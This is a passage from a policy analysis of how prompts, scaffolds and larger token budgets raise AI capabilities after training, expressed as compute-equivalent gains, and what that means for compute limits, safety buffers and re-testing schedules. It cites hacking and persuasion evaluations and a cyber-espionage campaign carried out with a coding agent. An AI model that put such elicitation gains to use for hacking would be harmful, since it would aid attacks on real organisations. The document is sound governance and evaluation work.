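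The survey also covers few hazardous tasks. Its benchmarks mostly test maths, programming and general knowledge, and its models date from 2023 or earlier. Davidson and colleagues mostly gave no CEG for agents that run chemistry experiments or browse the web. A language model without tools cannot do these tasks however much compute goes into training it, so $C'$ does not exist. Davidson and colleagues suggest comparing two agent scaffolds instead, so that the CEG measures the advantage of the better scaffold over the basic one. A regulator needs the same comparison if the original test used a basic agent.

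### Using the trend in scores

Where no suitable pair of models exists, testers can use the trend in scores as training compute grows. Suppose that the score rises by $b$ points for every tenfold increase in compute, so that $\text{score} = a + b\log_{10}C$. An enhancement that adds $g$ points then has

$$\text{CEG} = 10^{g/b}.$$

In the persuasion experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, persuasive effect rose by 1.59 points per tenfold increase in compute across all models, and a prompt to use facts and evidence added 2.29 points. The prompt therefore had about the same effect as multiplying training compute by $10^{2.29/1.59} \approx 28$. Uncertainty in the 1.59-point slope alone means this multiplier could be anywhere from 12 to 140.

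The choice of models matters even more. Among the open models with identical post-training, the slope was 1.83, which gives a CEG of 18. Among the commercial models, it was 0.32, which gives a CEG of 14 million, mainly because persuasiveness was only weakly related to training compute in that group. Davidson and colleagues warn that a CEG can be high because extra compute has little effect, rather than because the enhancement has a large one. The figure of 18 is the most defensible because differences in post-training can't distort its slope, but it still relies on the 2.29-point gain, which is an average that includes commercial models.

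One persuasion result allows a rough check of the method. Llama-3.1-8B's persuasive effect rose by about 3.1 points when a second model chose its replies. Based on the slope of persuasion against training compute for open models, that gain is equivalent to about 50 times the training compute. A direct comparison gives a similar estimate, because the enhanced Llama was about as persuasive as the older GPT-4o, which took roughly 50 times as much compute to train. The close agreement is partly luck, since the uncertainty in the slope allows a compute-equivalent gain (CEG) between 24 and 150, and GPT-4o had better post-training than Llama.

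#### METR's eight points

METR's 2024 experiment gives a much smaller value. Its better scaffolds raised GPT-4's success rate by eight percentage points, and replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in the best scaffold added about 25. Davidson and colleagues use common estimates of training compute, about $2 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP for GPT-3.5 and $2 \times 10^{25}$ for GPT-4, a tenfold difference. The scaffold improvements were therefore equivalent to using about $10^{8/25} \approx 2.1$ times as much training compute. OpenAI's post-training of GPT-4 also added about 25 points, which is equivalent to using about ten times as much.

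Within METR's margin of error, the scaffold gain could be from zero to about 16 points, which gives a CEG between 1 and 4.4. The 25-point step between the models is also uncertain. If METR had put as much work into scaffolds for GPT-3.5 Turbo and this had narrowed the step to 15 points, the same eight-point gain would be equivalent to multiplying training compute by 3.4. Strictly, the step should also be measured with the basic scaffold, because $C'$ refers to models without the enhancement.

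#### A rough value for larger token budgets

AISI reports its hacking results as time horizons, so converting them into training compute requires a different slope. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) places 179 models on a single capability scale using 1,324 scores from 38 benchmarks. It then estimates how capability rises with training compute within three families of Llama models, and how METR's time horizons rise with capability. Together, these estimates imply that ten times the training compute makes the time horizon about 4.2 times as long.

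The older of AISI's two models had a horizon six times as long with a budget of 50 million tokens as with 2.5 million. At Ho and colleagues' average slope, this gain is equivalent to using about 18 times the training compute. The slopes of individual Llama families give values from 11 to 57. Even that range is too narrow, because METR's horizons come mostly from software tasks at a 50% success rate and AISI's from hacking tasks at 80%. Still, these estimates suggest that for recent models a large token budget could be equivalent to a considerably larger increase in training compute than METR's scaffold improvements were in 2024.

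### Naptime gives only a bracket

With 20 attempts per task, Naptime raised GPT-4 Turbo's score on buffer overflows from 0.20 to 1.00, but nobody can convert this gain into a CEG because no model, whatever its size, did well with the original prompt. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 0.19 with that prompt, almost the same as GPT-4 Turbo. If GPT-4 Turbo took about as much training compute as GPT-4, the score rises by one percentage point per tenfold increase in compute, and the formula gives a CEG of $10^{80}$ for the 80-point gain.

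Suppose again that the capability threshold is a score of 0.5. With Naptime, GPT-4 Turbo passed and GPT-3.5 Turbo did not, so the threshold compute was between about $2 \times 10^{24}$ and $2 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP. With the original prompt, no model passed, so the threshold compute was above that of every model in the test. Naptime therefore lowered the threshold compute, but by a factor that could be barely more than 1 or in the hundreds.

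Both ends of the compute range are also uncertain. METR suspected that OpenAI had built GPT-4 Turbo on a different raw model from GPT-4, in which case its training compute could differ too. At the lower end, GPT-3.5 Turbo was tested without the extra prompt sentence that helped Gemini 1.5 Flash pass. Re-testing GPT-3.5 Turbo with that sentence, along with a few models of known and intermediate compute, would narrow the range, but finding a larger gain for GPT-4 Turbo would not.

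### When the gain depends on the model's size

A single CEG can describe a gain only if models of all sizes benefit equally. Davidson and colleagues report that step-by-step reasoning usually helped larger models more and that small models struggled to learn to use tools. Similarly, a University of Chicago team reports in Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* that the largest advances in training methods needed a great deal of compute to develop and validate.

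Let $C_0$ be the threshold compute without the enhancement, and let $G(C)$ be the CEG for a model with training compute $C$. With the enhancement, this model performs like an unaided one with compute $C \times G(C)$. The smallest model that passes with the enhancement therefore has compute $C^*$, where

$$C^* \times G(C^*) = C_0.$$

The conversion depends on the gain at the new threshold, which may be much smaller than the gain at the old one. Suppose $C_0$ is $2 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, $G$ is 20 at that level and 1 at $2 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, and $\log G$ rises linearly with the logarithm of compute in between.

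| Training compute (FLOP) | Gain $G$ | Compute of an equally capable unaided model |
|---|---|---|
| $2 \times 10^{24}$ | 1 | $2 \times 10^{24}$ |
| $5.4 \times 10^{24}$ | 3.7 | $2 \times 10^{25}$ |
| $1 \times 10^{25}$ | 8.1 | $8.1 \times 10^{25}$ |
| $2 \times 10^{25}$ | 20 | $4 \times 10^{26}$ |

The new threshold is $5.4 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, which is 3.7 times lower than the old one. A regulator who divided $C_0$ by 20 would have set it at $1 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP. By assumption, the enhancement doesn't improve a model trained with twice that compute, so a limit of $1 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP would restrict many models that can't do the task.

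The example follows a general rule. If $G$ grows in proportion to $C^s$ between the two thresholds, then

$$\frac{C_0}{C^*} = G(C_0)^{1/(1+s)}.$$

When $s$ is zero, the threshold falls by the full gain. In the example, $s$ is 1.3, so the threshold falls by a factor of $20^{1/2.3}$, or 3.7. When smaller models gain more than larger ones, $s$ is negative and the threshold falls by more than the gain at $C_0$. If that gain is 5 and $s$ is $-0.5$, the threshold falls by a factor of 25. Experiments have given conflicting results on whether weaker or stronger models usually gain more from scaffolds, so a regulator who has tested only a model at $C_0$ doesn't know whether to correct the result up or down.

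Testers can avoid much of this problem by fixing the compute of the model without the improvement and measuring how much less compute an improved model needs to match it. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) compares training methods this way, with a function $f(C)$ defined so that a model trained by the better method with compute $C/f(C)$ matches one trained by the older method with compute $C$. For elicitation, $f(C_0)$ is exactly the factor by which the threshold falls. In the example it is 3.7, although $G(C_0)$ is 20. Davidson and colleagues also mention this definition and note that the two definitions give different values when the gain varies with scale.

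To find $f(C_0)$, testers can use existing models. They take the smallest unaided model that passes and look for the smallest model that matches it with the enhancement. To find $G(C_0)$ in the example, they would need to know how an unaided model trained with $4 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP performs, and only the largest training runs so far have used that much compute.

Gundlach and colleagues found large differences of this kind in training methods. The Transformer, the design behind current language models, needed 7.9 times less compute than an older design called the LSTM to reach an easy target for predicting text, and 29 times less to reach a harder one. The models were tiny, with at most 29 million parameters, so the numbers can't be carried over to elicitation. But they show that a factor measured at one scale can be badly wrong at another.

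### Other ways to get the wrong factor

A straight line describes scores close to zero or 100% poorly. Ho and colleagues use an S-shaped curve, on which scores change slowly at both ends and quickly in the middle. At a score of 5%, the curve is only about a fifth as steep as at 50%. A tester who measures the slope among models that nearly all fail will find that scores barely rise with compute, and will then overestimate how much training compute a scaffold is equivalent to when it lifts a model into the middle of the curve. Tests of hazardous capabilities are prone to this error because most models fail them at first.

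Replacing scores with log-odds, which give more weight to changes near 0% and 100%, largely corrects for the curve. In METR's experiment, where GPT-3.5 Turbo must have succeeded on about 13% of tasks with the best scaffold, this lowers the CEG from 2.1 to 1.8. The correction is small because none of the scores were extreme. Using log-odds assumes that scores can range from 0% to 100%, which is not true if guessing earns marks or the answer key contains errors.

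#### Gains on one benchmark

A model's compute-equivalent gain (CEG) can vary widely between benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* fitted S-shaped curves to the scores of earlier models and estimated that reasoning training and longer thinking were together worth about a tenfold increase in pre-training compute, with a range from 1 to 100 times. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the CEG was four times as high on a maths contest as on a set of science questions. Reasoning brought essentially no improvement on about a tenth of the benchmarks.

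Part of that gain is elicitation in the strict sense, since a user can let Claude 3.7 Sonnet think for longer without changing its weights. Epoch AI estimates that reasoning training and longer thinking contributed about equally, so if the total gain is a factor of ten, each contributed a factor of about three. This estimate assumes that Claude 3.7 Sonnet is Claude 3.5 Sonnet with reasoning training added, which Anthropic has not confirmed in detail.

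Developers and scaffold builders tune their methods to the benchmarks that get the most attention, which can exaggerate the differences between benchmarks. A technique that suits a maths contest may do little for a hazardous task, so a regulator needs a CEG measured on the test that defines the capability threshold, or at least on several tests of the same skill.

#### Multiplying gains that overlap

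Multiplying the CEGs of several techniques can overstate their combined gain. The lower bounds for solved examples, step-by-step reasoning and LATS multiply to more than 2,300, but LATS already makes the model reflect on its attempts, so its gain probably includes much of the benefit of step-by-step reasoning. Davidson and colleagues suspected that such combinations have diminishing returns, but they had too little data to test this.

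Gundlach and colleagues tested whether the gains from individual improvements to training methods multiply. The product of the individual gains was 21.7, but a model with all of the improvements had a gain of 7.9. There is no reason to expect the combined gain from scaffolds and prompts to fall short by the same factor, but the experiment is easy to repeat for them. Testers should measure the gain of the complete system.

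Overlap also occurs when the original test already included part of the enhancement. Many recent models reason before they answer without being told to, so a prompt to think step by step may add almost nothing. Applying a CEG from 2022 to such a model would count the gain from reasoning twice.

#### Unpublished training compute

Most of these calculations rely on outside estimates of compute, some of which are little more than guesses. For GPT-4.5, Hackenburg and colleagues multiplied the estimate for GPT-4 by ten because industry insiders had suggested that ratio.

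Errors of this kind have little effect on a small CEG. If GPT-4 took only five times as much compute as GPT-3.5, the value for METR's scaffolds falls from 2.1 to 1.7, and if it took 20 times as much, the value rises to 2.6. The change is small because the gain from the scaffolds is only about a third of the improvement from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. But if the compute estimate for the smallest model that passes is wrong by a factor of two, the threshold compute is also wrong by a factor of two.

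It's also unclear what a model's training compute total should include. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) describes a developer using a large model to write training data for a smaller one. If the smaller model's total leaves out the compute that went into the larger one, it can fall below a limit that the combined total would exceed.

### Training methods that improve every year

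Two models trained at different times with the same compute can differ greatly in capability. In the persuasion experiments, the two versions of GPT-4o had the same estimated pre-training compute, but the newer one was 3.5 points more persuasive. At 1.59 points per tenfold increase in compute, that gain is equivalent to using about 160 times as much compute. It came from different post-training, which changed the model's weights, so it is not an elicitation gain.

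Several groups have estimated how fast the training compute needed for a given capability falls. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI, gives one estimate in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). Anson Ho gives another in *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a review for Epoch AI.

| Source | Yearly fall in compute for the same capability | Range |
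|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, December 2025 | 6 times | 1 to 50 |
| MIRI, December 2025 | 16 to 60 times in 2023–2025, about 20 expected for the next year | 2 to 200 |
| Epoch AI's review | About 10 times | 2 to 50 |

The estimates differ partly because they track different models. Ho and colleagues look at the most capable models at each date and leave out distilled ones, which learn from the output of a larger model. MIRI tracks the models that reach a given capability with the least compute so far. Threshold compute is also the minimum needed to reach a capability, so MIRI's approach is closer to what a regulator needs, but a few unusual models can easily distort its estimate. As Epoch AI points out, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, with similar performance and about a fifth of the training compute. Taken at face value, that pair implies that the compute needed for a given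 capability falls by a factor of more than 200 million a year.

Ignoring this progress makes the CEG look too small. Suppose a 2024 model with a new scaffold matches an unaided 2025 model that took ten times as much training compute. If methods improved sixfold in that year, a developer using 2024 methods would have needed 60 times the 2024 model's compute to match the 2025 model, so the CEG is 60, not 10. The same error makes the slope of performance against compute too steep when larger models are also newer, because part of their lead comes from better methods.

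Ho and colleagues avoid this by measuring the slope within model families whose members share the same training recipe. But the slope differed considerably among the three Llama families, so the estimated yearly improvement was 5, 4 or 20 times, depending on the family used. For lack of data, they also had to assume that methods improve equally at every scale. Gundlach and colleagues' results cast doubt on that assumption. In their extrapolation, two changes whose benefits depend on scale account for 88% of the progress up to 2023, measured in orders of magnitude: the switch from LSTMs to Transformers, and a better balance between model size and training data.

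Estimates of progress in training may also include some progress in elicitation. Many of the scores that Ho and colleagues used came from outside sources, which often tested different models with different scaffolds. If newer models tended to get better scaffolds, some of the apparent improvement in training came from elicitation, and a regulator who makes separate allowances for training and elicitation will count that part twice.

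Re-testing a released model avoids most of these difficulties because the model's weights and training compute are fixed, but the difficulties return when the regulator applies the result to new models. In the worked example, elicitation lowered the threshold by a factor of 3.7. Better training methods would lower it by the same factor in about nine months at Ho and colleagues' central rate, and in less than six months at the lower of MIRI's two rates. The regulator therefore needs to attach a date to the new threshold of $5.4 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP. If training methods improved sixfold a year, a developer starting a year later could reach the same capability with about $9 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP.

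## Setting a compute limit that allows for later gains

Re-tests show how far better elicitation has already lowered a threshold. People will go on finding better prompts, tools and scaffolds while a limit is in force, so the limit also needs a safety buffer, a margin for gains that nobody has found yet. If $C_0$ is the threshold compute in the original tests, the limit should be no higher than

$$L = \frac{C_0}{D \times F^{\,T}}.$$

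Here $D$ is the factor by which gains already demonstrated have lowered the threshold, $F$ is the factor by which new gains lower it each year, and $T$ is the number of years the limit must hold.

Testers can settle a dispute about $D$ by running more models, but $F$ is a forecast. $T$ depends on what a regulator can still do if the next re-test shows that a model has become dangerous. A developer can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, so the limit only has to hold until the next review. Someone who has downloaded the weights can combine them with any scaffold that appears later, so $T$ has no clear end.

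The formula covers only elicitation. A limit on new training also needs an allowance for better training methods, which reduce the compute needed to reach a given capability by a factor of about six each year, according to Ho and colleagues' central estimate.

### A forecast of the next year's gains

Lifland, Becker and Campos tried to estimate $F$ in *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements*, as part of work for the organisation SaferAI on assessing the risks of leading AI models. They listed 19 techniques published between May 2020 and October 2023, many of them from Davidson and colleagues' survey. Most techniques help only with some tasks, so they reduced each compute-equivalent gain to what they guessed it would be on an "average task". For example, they reduced the gain from fine-tuning a model to use a web browser from 20 on question answering to 8 overall.

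They then sorted the techniques into five categories and combined the gains, from the largest category $G_1$ to the smallest $G_5$:

$$G_{\text{total}} = G_1 \times G_2^{\,0.6} \times G_3^{\,0.36} \times G_4^{\,0.216} \times G_5^{\,0.13}.$$

The exponents shrink because the techniques overlap. The resulting trend is one order of magnitude a year, which would make $F$ equal to 10. But the 0.6 is a guess. Replacing it with 0.3 gives a trend of 0.6 orders of magnitude a year, or a factor of 4, and replacing it with 0.8 gives 1.6 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 40.

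Lifland and colleagues ask readers not to take the number too seriously. Many of their inputs are quick guesses, and the average task is not well defined. Newer techniques also tend to use more computation at run time, so part of the trend reflects higher spending. Their data probably also omit many techniques whose gains nobody had quantified, an error in the opposite direction. The researchers expect these errors to roughly cancel out, and they recommend experiments that measure performance directly.

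Lifland and colleagues' own figures are another reason to doubt a straight trend line. Their formula, with the final values for the five categories, gives a total gain of about 45,000 by October 2023. Yet they also argue that no enhancement could realistically make GPT-2 as good as GPT-4 at competitive programming, which caps the gain on that task below 10,000. Gains on a single model must level off somewhere, and a straight trend line ignores this. However, two enhancements combined without any loss on HotpotQA, a test that requires combining facts from several documents. The ReAct loop alone gave a gain of about 4 and the search agent LATS about 400. Together they gave about 1,850, slightly more than the product, although Lifland and colleagues had expected a large overlap.

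For prompts and scaffolds alone, a factor of 10 is probably too high, because the forecast includes fine-tuning. If only the prompting and scaffolding categories count, the formula gives a gain of 26 in May 2020 and about 440 in October 2023, which is growth by a factor of 2.3 a year. The trend also describes the gain for one model, while $F$ is the fall in the threshold. If larger models gain more, the threshold falls by less than that gain. If the gain varied with size as in the earlier worked example, a tenfold gain at $C_0$ would lower the threshold by a factor of 2.7.

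The data end before developers began to train models extensively for reasoning and agent work. That training may now provide some of the gains that once required scaffolds, or it may have increased the gains that scaffolds can add. The forecast provides no evidence about which is true.

### What the corrections do to a limit

The table assumes the original tests put the threshold at $2 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, about the training compute of GPT-4. It divides this by a demonstrated gain of 3.7, 5 or 20. The first value comes from the worked example in which smaller models gain less, and the other two are the ends of AISI's range for elicitation. It then divides each result by 4 or 10, the lowest and central values in the SaferAI forecast, to allow for one year of future gains.

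Lifland and colleagues list training compute estimates for several older models: $2.5 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP for Google's PaLM, $2 \times 10^{24}$ for GPT-3.5, $8.1 \times 10^{23}$ for Llama 2, $5.5 \times 10^{23}$ for Llama 65B and $2.7 \times 10^{23}$ for Llama 33B. Each cell gives the smallest model above the limit, out of these five and GPT-4.

| Demonstrated gain | No buffer | Buffer of 4 | Buffer of 10 |
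|---|---|---|---|
| 3.7 | $5.4 \times 10^{24}$, GPT-4 | $1.4 \times 10^{24}$, GPT-3.5 | $5.4 \times 10^{23}$, Llama 65B |
| 5 | $4.0 \times 10^{24}$, GPT-4 | $1.0 \times 10^{24}$, GPT-3.5 | $4.0 \times 10^{23}$, Llama 65B |
| 20 | $1.0 \times 10^{24}$, GPT-3.5 | $2.5 \times 10^{23}$, Llama 33B | $1.0 \times 10^{23}$, Llama 33B |

The choice between a gain of 3.7 and 5 matters much less than the size of the buffer, since the same models lie above the limit in both rows. With no buffer and a gain of 5, a developer could still train a model the size of PaLM. With a buffer of 10, the limit would rule out Llama-3.1-8B, which is small enough to run on a good home computer.

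The figure in the bottom right corner is probably too low. It assumes that testers have already found a twentyfold gain and that people will find another tenfold gain within a year. If the gains overlap, people have less left to find when $D$ is large.

Low limits are also harder to enforce. A developer would need about 550 A100 chips running at full speed for a year to reach $5.4 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, but only about ten to reach $1 \times 10^{23}$. Inspectors can find large data centres much more easily than ten chips in an office.

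### Margins measured in capability

A buffer can also go on the test result. METR (2024) does this in an example protocol for testing how well models act on their own. It sorts tasks into seven levels, from a few minutes of human work to several weeks. The evaluator averages the success rate within each level, adds up the averages to get $L$, and converts the sum into a time horizon in hours:

$$H = \frac{4^{L}}{60}.$$

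A model that succeeds on 100%, 94%, 80%, 50% and 10% of tasks at the first five levels, and on none at the last two, has an $L$ of 3.34 and a horizon of 1.7 hours. The evaluator then raises the score to allow for further training or several months of elicitation, and compares the result with the level judged dangerous.

METR does not say how large this adjustment should be. It offers one deliberately conservative rule, that a model with a horizon under one hour is unlikely to pose a risk of catastrophe above 0.1%, even if the developer scales it up fourfold. The leading models' horizons are probably now too long for this rule to apply. AISI, using a different measure, estimates that a recent model can handle hacking tasks about four hours long with a large token budget.

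METR's companion guidelines include a way to make evaluators accountable for their margins. Evaluators declare that they know of no easy way to improve the results dramatically and that their margin is sufficient. Another team can later try to raise the score, and anyone can compare the projection with the model's actual performance. METR had not yet run a full evaluation this way when it wrote the guidelines. A record of such comparisons would be a far better basis for $F$ than the SaferAI forecast.

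A simpler method is to lower the pass mark. As Davidson and colleagues describe it, Anthropic's 2023 policy counted a task as passed if the model succeeded 10% of the time, and treated the threshold as reached if the model passed half of the tasks. This method requires no conversion into training compute. A model that scores 35% at release and 55% a year later would already exceed a pass mark of 30% at release.

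Lowering the pass mark doesn't work when a test elicits almost none of a model's ability. Before Naptime, GPT-4 Turbo scored at most 0.20 on buffer overflows, so halving a pass mark of 0.5 to 0.25 would not have caught it. A mark low enough to catch it would also have caught GPT-3.5 Turbo, which gained almost nothing from Naptime. Lower pass marks can therefore supplement competent elicitation but not replace it.

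### Re-testing intervals at Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, called for new tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute and every three months. Effective compute counts gains from better training methods as extra compute. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives the example of three times the compute used three times as efficiently, which is a ninefold increase in effective compute.

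For released models, only the interval in months could trigger a re-test, because a model's effective compute stays the same after training. The policy also aimed for a sixfold buffer in effective compute. If a developer used up a factor of four before the next test, only a factor of 1.5 remained for everything else, which is less than the 2.1-fold gain from METR's better scaffolds in 2024.

In October 2024, Anthropic reported on its first year under the policy. It had finished one round of tests three days late, and lengthened the interval between rounds to six months to avoid rushed elicitation. Some of its tests had lacked basic techniques, such as taking the best of several answers. In one domain, Anthropic had not explicitly designed the tests to establish the sixfold buffer, and it said its techniques could not predict such a buffer with confidence. It judged the risk small because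 its models were improving fairly smoothly with scale. That argument applies less well to a sudden improvement in scaffolds than to larger models.

The version that took effect in July 2026 requires Anthropic to publish a Risk Report covering all its publicly deployed models every three to six months. Anthropic must also publish a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, or within 30 days of finding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds. An increase in effective compute by a set multiple is no longer a trigger. The discovery of a better scaffold for a model already on sale isn't one either, so reporting it could wait until the next regular Risk Report.

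In its first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to run new tests after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. Google DeepMind (2025) describes early-warning evaluations and safeguards that begin before a model reaches a critical capability level. In April 2026 the company added "tracked capability levels" in certain domains. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside review, welcomes the new levels but criticizes the framework for still relying on the company's own judgment, with little external accountability.

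A public regulator would face the same trade-off as the two companies, although their schedules don't legally limit training compute. Re-testing more often catches new gains sooner but leaves less time to look for them, and a hurried re-test can wrongly suggest that nothing has changed.

### The EU code and a draft treaty

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, from July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show they comply with the AI Act. Under its safety chapter, developers of models with systemic risk should use state-of-the-art elicitation, which can include better scaffolds, more run-time computation and fine-tuning. This elicitation must at least match what realistic attackers could do. Developers should also include a safety margin that accounts for improvements after the assessment and abilities the tests may have missed, but the code doesn't specify how large the margin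 should be.

These duties apply only to models classed as posing systemic risk, and the AI Act presumes that a model poses such risk if its training compute is above $10^{25}$ FLOP. If re-tests lowered a threshold to $5.4 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, a model just above that level could be dangerous without triggering the presumption. The European Commission can designate a model below $10^{25}$ FLOP as posing systemic risk because of its capabilities, and it can change the compute threshold as technology develops.

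MIRI's Technical Governance Team proposes much stricter rules in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). The draft treaty would ban training runs above $10^{24}$ FLOP and, separately, post-training above $10^{23}$ FLOP. It also allows these limits to be lowered later. The training limit happens to equal the table's result for a demonstrated gain of 20 with no buffer, but the team set it to prevent superintelligence and did not derive it from a particular hazardous test.

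A separate limit on post-training would prevent developers from improving an existing model with a large amount of further training. But it would not affect prompts and scaffolds, or stop fine-tuning that uses little compute. Davidson and colleagues found that fine-tuning usually took less than 1% of the original training compute. For a model at the treaty's training limit, 1% is $10^{22}$ FLOP, a tenth of what the post-training limit allows.

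### A low limit, a moving one or more kinds of limit

The best argument for a low fixed limit is that a developer who is stopped unnecessarily can train the model later, but nobody can undo the release of dangerous weights. A low limit also does not depend on testers finding the right scaffold in time. METR similarly argues for conservative early thresholds because a developer can pause, gather better evidence and then resume.

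However, a large buffer forbids a lot of harmless training. A limit of $10^{24}$ FLOP would rule out new models with the training compute of GPT-3.5, although Naptime did not bring GPT-3.5 Turbo up to the threshold on buffer overflows. The limit would also apply to models for translation or medical research that nobody had shown to be dangerous. Even with a buffer, a fixed limit goes out of date as training methods improve.

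Regulators who revise the limit after each re-test can start with a smaller buffer and tighten the limit when the evidence requires it, but the revision may come too late. GPT-4 Turbo had been available for about seven months when Project Zero published its results, and a regulator would have needed more time to check them and change the rules.

Even a regulator who revises the limit every six months needs a considerable buffer. At the SaferAI forecast's rates of 4x and 10x a year, elicitation lowers the threshold by a factor of 2 to 3.2 in six months. Better training methods lower it by another factor of 2.4 at Ho and colleagues' central rate. Together they lower it by a factor of about 5 to 8, or somewhat less if the two estimates count some of the same progress. Developers would also find it hard to plan a training run if the limit might fall by that much before the run ended.

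Many of the gains come from run-time computation, so limiting it would address the cause more directly. Such limits are easiest to apply when a model runs on its developer's servers. Davidson and colleagues suggest that developers could reduce the need for a large buffer by monitoring use, restricting risky features and limiting how often customers call the model.

Small-scale misuse is hard to prevent by capping inference compute. An attempt at one of AISI's hacking tasks with a budget of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average, so a cap low enough to prevent it would also stop many ordinary coding agents. Monitoring the content of requests is more precise, but it can be slow or fail. Anthropic detected the espionage campaign that used Claude Code after the attackers had already broken into several organisations. A cap on the total computation in a data centre might limit how many attacks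 someone can run at once, but it would not prevent a single attack from succeeding.

### A filter or a ban

The right size for a buffer depends on what happens to models above the compute limit. Heim and Koessler defend compute thresholds as an easy-to-apply first filter that identifies models for closer scrutiny. Other evidence, such as capability tests, should then determine which safeguards a model needs.

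In *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), machine-learning researcher Sara Hooker argues that the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changes quickly, and that the thresholds governments have adopted are likely to fail. Smaller models often outperform larger ones, and training compute does not reflect improvements made at run time. She recommends thresholds that adjust as models change, combined with other measures of risk.

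Post-release elicitation gains support Hooker's criticism, but they are a more serious problem for a ban on training than for a filter that triggers testing. A filter set too low subjects harmless models to unnecessary tests, while a ban set too low prevents them from being trained at all. A regulator could therefore put a generous buffer on the testing threshold and a smaller one on the ban.

But testing costs money. METR designed its protocol to take about a month and cost up to about $2 million. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate of around $50 million for GPT-4's training compute. At the same price per operation, a run of $10^{24}$ FLOP would cost $2.5 million, so the evaluation could cost almost as much as the training. A filter set at $10^{24}$ FLOP would need a cheap first test, which could miss the gains that the buffer was meant to allow for.

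### Models that are already public

A new compute limit can't remove model weights that people have already downloaded. Llama-3.1-405B took about as much training compute as GPT-4o, so it exceeds every limit in the table. A government could forbid companies to train another model of that size, but existing copies would still work and would benefit from each new scaffold.

A limit on further training would control only expensive changes to these models. Wei and colleagues needed less than $36 of computing to improve a downloadable model's hacking score. If open models turn out to be dangerous, a government may have to concentrate on protecting potential targets, for example by paying to find and patch vulnerable software before attackers exploit it.

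Publishing a model's weights therefore calls for a larger buffer than training the model or offering it through a server. METR makes a similar distinction in its protocol by asking developers who plan to release weights to consider what others could add by fine-tuning. OpenAI ran a test of this kind when it tried to make gpt-oss dangerous before releasing it, but it could use only the methods of 2025. If $F$ really were 4 a year, a buffer meant to last three years would have to be 64, and the model would still be available after the buffer ran out.
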